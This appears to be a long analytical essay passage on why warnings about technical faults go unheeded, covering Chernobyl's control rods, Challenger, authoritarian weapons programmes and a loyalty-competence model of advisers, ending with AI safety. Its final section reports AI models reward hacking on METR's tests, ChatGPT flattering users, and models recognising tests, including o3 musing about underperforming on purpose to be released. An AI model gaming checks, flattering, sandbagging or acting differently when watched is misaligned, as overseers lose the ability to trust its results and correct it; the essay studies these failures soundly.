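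When an absorbing rod left its channel, water would have filled the space and gone on absorbing neutrons. To prevent this, the designers hung a length of graphite called a displacer below most of the rods. With the rod fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below. If an operator then pressed the emergency button, this happened:

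1. The rod and its displacer began to move down together.
2. At the bottom of the channel, graphite pushed out the water.
3. The graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than the water had, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up.
4. The absorbing part of the rod followed from above, but it took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

One rod made little difference. But if operators had withdrawn nearly all of the 211 rods, most of them would push water out of the bottom of the core at once when reinserted. The core was so large that its lower part could behave almost like a separate reactor, and the absorbers entering at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom.

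The danger therefore depended on how much absorbing material was still in the core. Operators measured this as an equivalent number of control rods, a figure called the operating reactivity margin. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, the emergency system slowed the reaction strongly. At 15 rods, the legal minimum, its effect was weak for the first six seconds. At 7 rods, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

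Another property of the reactor could turn a brief rise in power into a runaway. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the water boiled harder, the reaction could speed up, which made more steam and sped it up again. According to the design documents, extra steam would slow the reaction. In a reactor whose fuel had been in use for some time, it strongly accelerated the reaction instead. The designers had calculated that an RBMK that lost its cooling water would eventually shut itself down, but calculations from 1980 onwards showed that the reaction would run away.

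On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power unexpectedly fell almost to zero. The staff raised it to about 200 megawatts of heat, less than a third of what the test plan required, and by then almost all the control rods were out of the core. At the end of the test, for reasons nobody has established, an operator pressed the emergency button to insert the rods. Within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers think the rods going in were probably decisive, but they do not claim to know exactly what started the surge, and they list other faults that could have caused a similar accident.

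### Who knew about the rods

Soviet specialists had found much of this years before the accident.

| Date | What they found or proposed | What happened before April 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | After an accident at the Leningrad plant, a ministry commission recommended work on a faster emergency system | The official cause was a badly made fuel channel. Plant managers did not learn the real causes, and nobody installed a faster system |
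| 1977 | The chief designer proposed that an emergency signal should also push short rods in from below | Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, did not adopt it |
| 1980 | The design institute listed conditions that made the reactor less stable, including a low rod margin | Nobody restricted operation at low power |
| Late 1983 | Start-up tests at Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and at Chernobyl 4 showed that rods going in could speed up the reaction | The start-up commissions proposed remedies, and nobody carried them out |
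| 1984 | The chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw | The limit never reached the operating rules |

The rod effect was observed in 1983 at two reactors, one of which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the RBMK, called the effect extremely dangerous. It described one plausible case in which a turbine switches off, the power falls by half and the emergency system then speeds up the reaction. It added that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

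Engineers had carried out the tests, reported the result and proposed repairs, all in writing, and the documents mention no one who suffered for it, so fear does not explain why nothing happened. The warning failed later, when acting on it meant spending money or reducing output. The IAEA's advisers report a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Even the chief designer's proposed limit was too weak. It would have let operators withdraw 150 rods completely, and the Shteynberg commission estimated that the margin could then have been as low as 3 to 5 rods.

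The operators knew they had to keep a margin of at least 15 rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the rule dated from the Leningrad accident, and staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought it was meant to help them spread the power evenly through the core. They did not know the main reason for the rule, which was that the emergency button might not work without the margin. They also could not check the margin quickly, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. They broke the rule on the night of the accident, and had broken it for several hours the previous day.

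The argument from need fits this case poorly. The state plainly needed these reactors, and they met that need every day by producing electricity. The designers wrote that RBMK plants supplied too much of their local grids' power for an emergency system that always shut the reactor down completely, so they designed one that would usually reduce power in a controlled way and keep the plant running. Because the country needed the electricity, a warning that called for lower output or a long shutdown was unwelcome.

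No independent inspector could insist on a repair. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design. The ministry, which had grown out of Beria's atomic administration, knew about the fault and did not repair it, even though it had received more protection than almost any other organisation for its honesty about bombs. An expert quoted by the Shteynberg commission thought that long experience with military reactors had taught Soviet engineers to rely on correct instructions for safety.

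It is unclear whether any Soviet leader heard the warning in time. The IAEA's account names institutes, other organisations and power plants as the recipients. An engineer at Ignalina in 1983 could tell the truth without the Politburo learning of it, and the Politburo had no equivalent of the August 1949 bomb test from which it could learn that something was wrong.

### Challenger

Democracies also lose people to faults that engineers have warned about. On 28 January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between sections of its solid-fuel boosters, and burning gas escaped through one of the joints.

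Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that the problem could destroy a shuttle. On the evening before the Challenger launch, he and his colleagues recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged the recommendation. A senior Thiokol manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

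Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, described a wider disagreement in an appendix to its report. Engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked what caused the managers' "fantastic faith in the machinery", since their figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

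Part of the answer was that the shuttle had already flown 24 times without a loss. This was weaker evidence than it looked. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, there was still about a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record gave managers almost no reason to prefer their own estimate. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If every flight had carried the small risk the managers estimated, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Years of normal operation were just as poor a guide to how an RBMK reactor would behave with nearly all its control rods withdrawn.

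Before the accidents, the two countries failed in much the same way. Engineers had found each fault by testing or inspection and reported it, but managers kept the machine in service because it had worked so far. American engineers were in less personal danger than Soviet engineers had been under Stalin, but NASA still flew the shuttle. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank hit its wing. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without destroying one, and NASA had kept flying.

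The response to Challenger was very different from the response to Chernobyl. President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission within a week, and it held public hearings. Feynman dipped a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water in front of television cameras to show that it lost its springiness in the cold. Boisjoly and another Thiokol engineer, Allan McDonald, contradicted their own managers in testimony, and the company took both men off their normal work. Members of Congress had to protect McDonald by threatening Thiokol's contracts, and the company then put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The commission published its report in June, and no shuttle flew again until September 1988.

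Soviet engineers fixed their reactors faster than their government explained the Chernobyl accident. Within six weeks of the explosion, they had drawn up the main changes, several of which specialists had proposed years earlier. But when the Soviet delegation described the accident to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986, it blamed an improbable series of violations by the operators. The Soviet report conceded the danger from steam, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but it did not mention that the emergency rods could raise the power. The delegation's leader, Valery Legasov, was deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, which had warned about the rods more than a year earlier.

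The foreign experts found the Soviet explanation plausible and repeated much of it. Later that year, some analysts had trouble reproducing the power surge from steam alone and looked for another cause. Western specialists appear to have been the first to publicly suggest the control rods as a cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. That summer a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each.

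The Shteynberg commission, which a new Soviet regulator set up in 1990, found that several of the operators' alleged violations, such as running the reactor at low power, had broken no rule. The IAEA's advisers revised their verdict in 1992. They called it "reprehensible" that the fault in the rods had been known for so long and left in place, although they still blamed the operators for changing the test as they went along.

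## When need did not protect: China, Germany, Iraq and present-day cases

People remember Stalin's bomb and Korolev's rockets because they worked, which makes them a poor sample for judging how rulers treat engineers. Suppose twenty rulers badly need a weapon, and ten of them protect engineers who report faults. Eight of those ten get the weapon, as do two of the ten who protect nobody. A historian who knows only about the ten successes will see that eight of those rulers protected their engineers, and may conclude that need makes a ruler protective four times out of five, when in this example it does so half the time. Avoiding this selection bias requires looking at the failures too.

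### Seventeen bomb projects

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, compares nuclear weapons projects across countries. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects three reviews of the book and a reply from Hymans. Seven countries started bomb projects between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all seven succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten more that have tried since 1970, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and the average time had risen to seventeen years.

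Hymans counted only countries that had seriously pursued a bomb and left out those that had merely explored the idea. His study is a useful test of the argument from need because every government on his list wanted a bomb enough to commit to a dedicated project. A lack of need therefore cannot easily explain the failures. He concedes that some rulers were keener than others, but he concludes from his case studies that keenness had mixed effects. Mao's great interest in the bomb, for example, both helped and harmed the Chinese project.

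Hymans blames bad management. He argues that a project runs well when its leaders give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. He expects this much more in states where rules and career officials limit the leader's power than in "neo-patrimonial" states, where posts and decisions depend on the ruler's personal favour. Hibbs (2013), reviewing the book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, agrees that how leaders organise a nuclear programme will probably decide whether it succeeds.

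This is hard to measure. Hymans judged each country's institutions by weighing many kinds of qualitative evidence, including the conclusions of country specialists, and he admits that other researchers would find this hard to repeat. He also compared the countries on an index of government capacity, but calls it "really very crude". The United States ranks below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on that index, although it ran the most efficient bomb project in history.

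One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, points to a bigger anomaly, which is that the Soviet Union under Stalin was a neo-patrimonial state but had the second most efficient project. Hymans answers that Soviet leaders respected the nuclear programme's autonomy. That is roughly true of Kurchatov and Khariton, but not of the geologists sent to camps for finding too little uranium. Autonomy is also not quite the same as protection for honest reports, because a physicist who runs his own laboratory can still lie about its progress.

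### China: protection from above, violence from below

Mao regarded scientists with Western training as members of a hostile class, whom he could use but not fully trust. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010) describes how Party branches humiliated scientists during the campaigns of the early 1950s and made them confess to crimes they had not committed. Those who had returned from the United States suffered most. The government gave the Academy of Sciences almost no part in national defence, partly because it was relying on Soviet engineers.

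It did call on physicists when it had to. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the army suspected that American forces were firing "atomic shells" and sent the physicist Wang Ganchang to the front with a Geiger counter. He checked the fragments and reported that they were no more radioactive than usual. His report was honest, though also reassuring. He later became one of the main architects of the Chinese bomb.

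The leadership's attitude changed when it decided to build that bomb. In January 1956 Mao and most of his senior colleagues, with more than 1,300 officials, came to hear members of the Academy lecture on the state of science. One scientist wrote in his diary that he had not expected the government to consider science so important. Wang attributes the sudden interest to the need for nuclear weapons. This supports the argument from need, but the scientists gained attention and money, which a ruler can give without promising safety.

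Qian Xuesen's career shows how much an expert's accuracy can depend on whether anyone will test his claims. Qian had been a leading rocket scientist in California before he returned to China in 1955 and helped to found its missile programme. In June 1958, at the height of the Great Leap Forward, an article under his name in *China Youth Daily* estimated how much grain a field could produce. It assumed that plants could use 30 per cent of the sunlight falling on the field, though ordinary crops capture only about 1 per cent, and that a fifth of the plant was edible. It suggested that yields could be more than twenty times the current figure of 2,000 *jin* per *mu*, or about 300 tonnes per hectare. The current figure, about 15 tonnes per hectare, was itself exaggerated. Li Rui, a former secretary to Mao, later recalled Mao citing the article as a reason he had believed the harvest reports.

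Qian may have believed his calculation, which gave an upper limit and not the yield of any actual farm. Nobody was going to test it by growing 300 tonnes of rice on a hectare and hold him responsible for the result, but his missiles had to fly. The first Dongfeng-2 crashed soon after launch in March 1962, and the engineers spent two years finding and correcting its faults. According to Science and Technology Daily (2015), Qian led a discussion among 3,000 people in 1963 on how to develop China's missiles, and the Dongfeng-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964.

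In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, in which students, workers and officials attacked supposed enemies of socialism in their own institutions. The Seventh Ministry, which built the missiles, split into warring factions. On 17 March 1967 the leadership put it under military control, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, personally ordered measures to protect Qian and other scientists. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the nuclear and missile programmes, had been shielding their staff from political interference for years, and Hymans gives him much of the credit for the programmes' success. The Dongfeng-3 missile still flew successfully on 26 May and 10 June 1967, and a week later China exploded its first hydrogen bomb.

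But on 8 June 1968, members of one of the ministry's factions beat Yao Tongbin to death. He had trained in Britain and directed the institute that developed materials for China's rockets. Zhou ordered an investigation and had officials draw up a list of important specialists for soldiers to protect, reportedly by force if necessary. Even so, Zhao Jiuzhang, who had helped plan the satellite programme from the start, killed himself that October after months of persecution.

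Yao's death matters to the argument from need, even though nobody killed him for reporting a fault in a missile. The state needed him, and its premier had already ordered protection for scientists in his ministry, but he died anyway. The argument assumes that the ruler controls who gets punished. Mao needed missiles, but he also wanted a mass movement against experts and officials, and once it was under way, the premier's order did not stop a colleague from killing Yao with a steel bar.

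The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* describes harm to nuclear installations as well as the arrest and disgrace of leading scientists. The number of publications available by subscription inside China fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968. The CIA was observing from a distance, and it complained in the document that the lack of journals and visitors had made Chinese science hard to assess.

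Hymans attributes China's mixed results to a contest within the regime. The nuclear programme advanced quickly when President Liu Shaoqi's faction, which favoured rules and professional administration, was stronger, and struggled when Mao's was. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, doubts this explanation because China's submarine-launched missile, which suffered most from Maoist politics, was still slow to develop after Mao died and those politics ended.

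### Germany: an honest report about a bomb nobody was counting on

In July 1937 the newspaper of the SS, the Nazi Party's security force, called Werner Heisenberg a "white Jew". Heisenberg, who was not Jewish, taught Einstein's relativity, which supporters of "German physics" wanted to remove from the universities. He wrote to the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, and his mother passed the letter to Himmler's mother, whom her family knew. The SS investigated him for a year. On 21 July 1938 Himmler told Heisenberg that he disapproved of the attack and had stopped any further ones. He told his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, that Germany could not do without a man who could still train a generation of physicists.

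Himmler also advised Heisenberg to keep scientific results separate from the person and politics of the scientist who found them. Heisenberg could use relativity as long as he did not praise Einstein. Sergei Vavilov offered the Party's philosophers much the same bargain in the Soviet dispute over physics. But Heisenberg did not get the Munich chair that had started the quarrel. It went to an opponent of modern physics in 1939.

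Himmler protected Heisenberg in July 1938 because of a general belief that good physicists were useful. No one in Germany was thinking of an atomic bomb then, because chemists in Berlin did not discover nuclear fission until that December. An acquaintance between the two families also helped Heisenberg's letter reach Himmler.

Four years later the regime did consider building a bomb. On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and several senior officers in Berlin. Speer recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg saw no theoretical obstacle to a bomb but said that the technical preparations would take years. The physicists then asked for so little money that Speer was surprised. He concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the project remained small and focused mainly on building a reactor.

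The forecast was sound. The United States, with far greater resources and safe from air raids, needed three more years. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg was glad to discourage Speer, and both men described the meeting after the war, when each had a reputation to protect. Either way, he gave a Nazi minister a sober estimate and came to no harm. He was in a good position to do so because Hitler was not relying on a bomb and had set no date for one, while promising a weapon would have obliged Heisenberg to produce it.

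The meeting points to another distortion in the historical record. An honest estimate can persuade a ruler to abandon a project or keep it small, and few people later cite an unbuilt weapon as an example of frank engineering. Counting only successful projects can therefore hide some cases in which engineers reported honestly without being punished, as well as many cases of repression.

Germany's rocket programme comes closer to fitting the argument from need. In March 1944 the secret police arrested Wernher von Braun, the technical head of the V-2 missile, for defeatist talk and for caring more about spaceflight than weapons. His military superior, Walter Dornberger, and Speer secured his release within weeks because he was needed for the missile. As with the physicist Landau in Moscow, his usefulness got him released but had not prevented his arrest.

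### Iraq: a ruler whom his scientists could mislead

Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme began in earnest after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar was in detention at the time. The security services had arrested him in 1980 after he spoke up for an imprisoned colleague, Hussain al-Shahristani, who had refused to work on weapons. Saddam's government released Jafar and put him in charge of enriching uranium. Al-Shahristani remained in prison until 1991.

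Hymans treats Iraq as a clear case of a programme ruined by political control. He writes that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks", and that the pressure became unbearable once Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over in 1987. Kampani reads the same evidence differently, noting that Saddam largely left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987 and they had little to show for it. Kampani blames Jafar, who preferred an unproven component to a proven method of separating uranium and kept his teams from talking to one another. Iraq was also short of skilled people and industry. And if Saddam's way of ruling made advanced weapons impossible, it is hard to see how Iraq built ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

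The difference between those programmes may be partly due to how soon anyone could see a failure. Iraq fired its missiles and used its chemical weapons during the war with Iran, so it learned quickly whether they worked. Its uranium plants were secret and years from completion, and Saddam could not judge a physicist's account of them.

The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists for *Unclear Physics* (2016), emphasises this weakness. She argues that Saddam's state lacked the capacity to supervise the programme, and the scientists could make it look healthier than it was. She also thinks Iraq came closer to a bomb than Hymans allows. In both accounts, frightening the scientists did not make them report truthfully.

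Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, found the same problem across the government. According to his 2004 report, which drew on interviews with captured officials, Saddam knew his subordinates tended to lie. He had once checked their claims by touring sites himself, but he did this less as he became more reclusive in the late 1990s. The officials had reasons to shift blame onto Saddam after his fall. Still, the account fits what happened in the Soviet Union, where Beria got better information about what he could go and see.

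In 1951 the Argentine president, Juan Perón, announced that Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist with a laboratory on a lake island, had produced controlled nuclear fusion. Perón had given Richter everything Hymans recommends, including money, freedom from interference and a patriotic cause, but had no one to check Richter's claims. When a group of Argentine physicists finally inspected the laboratory in 1952, they found no fusion. Kampani argues that a ruler has to appraise his experts as well as motivate them, and that he seldom has the knowledge to do it himself. The argument from need leaves this out. Secrecy makes appraisal harder because it removes a programme from the institutions that would normally examine it.

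### Why a ruler may prefer a less able adviser

Fuhrmann asks why leaders keep meddling in projects they badly want if meddling ruins them. One answer is that a ruler may fear able, well-informed subordinates, because they are more dangerous as well as more useful. "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, describes this trade-off between loyalty and competence (a vizier is a ruler's chief minister). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of this trade-off in autocracies.

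Egorov and Sonin give a newer version in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026). A ruler is in real danger from an opponent with probability q. He can take a precaution that always saves him but costs C, so he wants to take it only when the danger is real. He appoints an adviser, who reads the situation correctly with probability a. If the adviser sees danger and reports it, the ruler survives and pays him a wage w. The adviser can instead say that all is well. If the danger is real, the ruler then falls and the opponent rewards the adviser with R. If it is not, the ruler survives and punishes the adviser by k.

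An adviser who has seen signs of danger works out the probability d that they are genuine:

d = qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

He lies if dR − (1 − d)k is greater than w. Rearranged, this means that he lies when

R > w + (w + k)(1 − q)(1 − a) / (qa).

The right-hand side falls as a rises, so a more able adviser will betray the ruler for a smaller reward. Suppose q is 0.2, w is 1 and k is 4. An adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time can be 83 per cent sure that a danger he has seen is real, so he will lie for any reward above about 2.05. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time can be only 50 per cent sure, so he will not lie for less than 6.

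The ruler does not know what reward his opponent has offered. Suppose that 60 per cent of possible advisers could expect more than 2.05, and 22 per cent more than 6. Let taking the precaution add 1 to the ruler's loss, and let losing power add S, the stakes. His expected loss is then S times his chance of losing power, plus the chance that he takes the precaution.

| Adviser | Chance that the ruler falls | Chance that he takes the precaution | Expected loss if S is 2 | Expected loss if S is 6 |
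|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able (right 95% of the time) | 12.4% | 9.2% | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Less able (right 80% of the time) | 7.5% | 25.0% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

An able adviser rarely prompts a needless precaution, but he is more likely than a less able one to betray the ruler. The ruler is therefore better off with the able adviser when the stakes (S) are low, as when he expects a comfortable exile if he loses power, and with the less able one when they are high, as when he expects to be shot. The choice changes when S is about 3.2 times the cost of the precaution.

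The formula has a more hopeful implication for engineers, which Egorov and Sonin do not discuss. The reward needed to make an adviser lie is never less than his wage. If no opponent would pay an engineer that much to conceal a danger, the engineer will never betray the ruler, however able he is, and the ruler should hire the best he can find. This would help to explain why Stalin could tolerate brilliant bomb designers, since knowing how to compress plutonium did not help anyone to overthrow him. A minister or general who controls the finished weapons and decides which reports go further up could be more useful to an opponent. Kapitsa moved closer to that position when he began arguing about who should command.

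But the advisers in this model lie out of ambition and never hide problems out of fear, so the model explains whom a ruler appoints better than it explains why an engineer keeps quiet about a cracked weld. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their original version a "toy model", useful for a rough picture but not for precise forecasts.

### How repression makes the advice worse

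In the newer paper, the ruler's own conduct determines the stakes. A leader who executes a defeated opponent faces fewer challenges for a while, but he also gains a reputation for killing opponents, so anyone who later defeats him will not dare to leave him alive. Because losing power is now more dangerous (S has risen), he appoints people who are more loyal but less able. Their worse advice makes a disastrous decision more likely. Since he can't undo his reputation, he has no reason to stop killing his opponents.

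Peaceful regimes can also last in this model. If no leader has killed a rival, each can hope to survive defeat and perhaps return, so the stakes remain low and able advisers are worth having. A ruler who consults two advisers instead of one can also appoint abler people, because a traitor is less sure of succeeding when the outcome depends on what the other adviser does. Soviet leaders gained something similar from rival design bureaus.

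Egorov and Sonin illustrate the theory with Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam's invasion of Kuwait and Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They note that Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and that he ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not support the war. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* describes Putin as having gone from relative competence to folly.

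The paper picks these examples because they ended badly, which is the reverse of the selection problem with Stalin's bomb. It also cites broader research finding that autocrats tend to pursue worse policies late in their rule. Francisco Franco is an exception, though his case partly supports the theory. He brought capable economic reformers into the Spanish government in 1957, after two decades in power, but only once his regime had become much less repressive.

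The theory would also explain why a ruler's need does not determine how he treats experts. A frightened ruler can need a weapon more than ever and still have stronger reasons to distrust the people who could tell him whether it works.

### Punishing failure, corruption and treason in the 2020s

Governments still arrest people in the weapons programmes they value most. Few of the known cases clearly involve an honest report about a fault, and the different charges should be kept separate.

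On 21 May 2025 Kim Jong Un watched workers at Chongjin, North Korea, try to launch a new 5,000-tonne destroyer sideways. The stern slid off too early, the bow stuck on the slipway, and the ship toppled over. State media reported it the next day, which was unusual. Kim called the accident a "criminal act" caused by carelessness and unscientific methods, and ordered repairs before a Party meeting in late June. The authorities detained at least four people, including the shipyard's chief engineer and a deputy director of the Party department that runs the arms industry.

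Within two days, investigators reported that the damage was less serious than first thought and that the side of the ship would take about ten days to restore. Satellite pictures showed the ship lying on its side, partly under water. The estimate was optimistic but not absurd, because Kim launched the ship again on 12 June, though it still needed work. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether an engineer had warned against the first launch. If one had, his colleagues would have learned little from the chief engineer's arrest about whether warnings were safe. They certainly learned that failing in front of Kim was dangerous. That danger, like the penalty L in the earlier example, can encourage an engineer to report a fault he expects the launch to reveal, provided that he is not punished for reporting it.

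In China the usual charge is corruption. In the summer of 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the leadership of the Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles. That October he removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had previously run weapons procurement, and the Party expelled Li the following year for taking and giving bribes. In December 2023 three senior executives of state arms and aerospace companies lost their seats on a national advisory body. Some of the replacements were later purged too. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including Wang Houbin, whom Xi had appointed to clean up the Rocket Force. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general and another former head of procurement.

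Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and some silos with lids that did not open properly. Its sources were anonymous, and outside specialists have questioned the story. If it is true, inspectors had been approving weapons that could not fire. Punishing them would defend honest reporting, because an inspector who takes a bribe to approve a faulty part misleads the ruler just as an engineer who hides a fault out of fear does.

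Outsiders have trouble telling such a campaign from a political purge, and engineers inside the system may not find it much easier. A corruption charge can be true and still be a pretext, if many officials take bribes and Xi prosecutes only those he distrusts. In that case, an honest engineer learns that his safety depends on his patron. He may also hesitate to report a bad missile that his superior certified, since investigators could treat everyone who signed the papers as guilty.

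Russia's case is the closest to the Soviet ones. Putin has boasted since 2018 of hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre in flight. In 2022 and 2023 the security service arrested three senior scientists from an institute in Novosibirsk that specialises in high-speed aerodynamics. Courts convicted two of them of treason in 2024 after closed trials. Anatoly Maslov, then in his late seventies, received 14 years, and the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk, received 15.

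The scientists were charged with passing secrets abroad, not with reporting that a missile did not work. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. But in an open letter of May 2023, their colleagues linked the arrests to ordinary professional acts such as speaking at international conferences and publishing in foreign journals. They wrote that the institute's own experts had repeatedly examined the material and found nothing secret in it. They said they could no longer see how to do their jobs when any article or lecture might lead to a treason charge, and they warned that the best students were refusing to join them.

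## Does misalignment show itself as a malfunction?

Putin can find out whether a hypersonic missile flies by launching one. The argument from need relies on such tests, because they soon expose an engineer who lied about whether a weapon works. The argument's fourth step assumes that AI is the same kind of technology. For that to be true, a misaligned AI system would have to fail where its owner could see it, and soon enough for somebody to be held responsible.

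Some misaligned systems do malfunction. A coding system that cheats delivers programs that do not work, and customers complain. But a system can also behave well until it meets untested conditions, much as the RBMK reactors ran normally with a dangerous fault in their control rods. Unlike a rocket, an AI system may also behave well because it has recognised that someone is testing it.

### Cheating and flattery

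Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a scoring program rates the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the score imperfectly measures what the developers want, the model can learn to raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked for a program that passes ten checks may write one that contains the ten expected answers and is useless for anything else.

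METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, so the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating.

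- If METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- If it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. The cheating was easy to see, but it left METR unsure how capable the model was, whereas a missile that falls short at least shows how far it can fly. Letting a model think for longer does not seem to stop the cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models exploit flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reason more, though the size of the effect differs a lot between models.

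Flattery is harder to notice than cheating, because the person it misleads usually enjoys it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but that the company had released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. A ruler is even less likely than those users to catch this fault, because he is used to agreement and a system that praises his plans will seem to be working.

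An engineer reports a fault only when r, the penalty for reporting it, is less than pL, where p is the chance that the fault is exposed and L is the penalty for having kept quiet about it. With r at 2 and L at 10, as before, p has to be above 0.2. Customers will probably discover within weeks that a coding system cheats, so p is high, as it is for a failed launch, and the engineer reports the cheating. If a system flatters its users and they like it, p may be below 0.2, and he will keep quiet about a fault that occurs every day.

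### Faults that need unfamiliar conditions

Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach a place instead of collecting a coin. Both goals produced the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not have known which one the agent had learned, even from a perfect score.

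This is a latent fault, like the one in the shuttle's rubber seals in warm weather, and ordinary testing is a poor way to find such faults. If a system misbehaves in one task out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. Researchers can search deliberately for inputs that set off rare failures, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computing power.

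AI developers have one advantage over NASA, which flew the shuttle only a few times a year. A popular AI system may perform a million tasks a day, so the same fault would appear about ten times on the first day after release. Somebody would still have to find those ten cases. Heavy use also does not reveal a fault if the conditions that trigger it have not yet arisen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors keep monitoring models after release, because some behaviour may emerge only in conditions unlike those in training. For example, if a system has only drafted military orders for a general to sign, nobody has seen what it would do with the authority to issue them.

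Before release, p might be only 0.05 for a fault of this kind, so an engineer who suspects it says nothing. Mass use raises p if the fault is merely rare, but raises it much less if the fault appears only in a new situation, because the engineer may be working somewhere else by the time that situation arises.

### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. In an early example from 2024, testers hid an odd sentence in a long text and asked Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus to find it. Claude found the sentence and remarked that someone might have put it there to see whether the model was paying attention.

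*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It gave each model 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

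The scores depend partly on the material. In a separate experiment, differences between the models that had produced the real-use records accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The scores also measure only whether a model can spot a test when asked to.

But models also raise the subject unasked in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that a task might be a test of its alignment, and raised the possibility of doing badly on purpose so that it would be released. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. According to Li and colleagues, the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent while Anthropic trained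 Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they aren't comparable with each other. They are also minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

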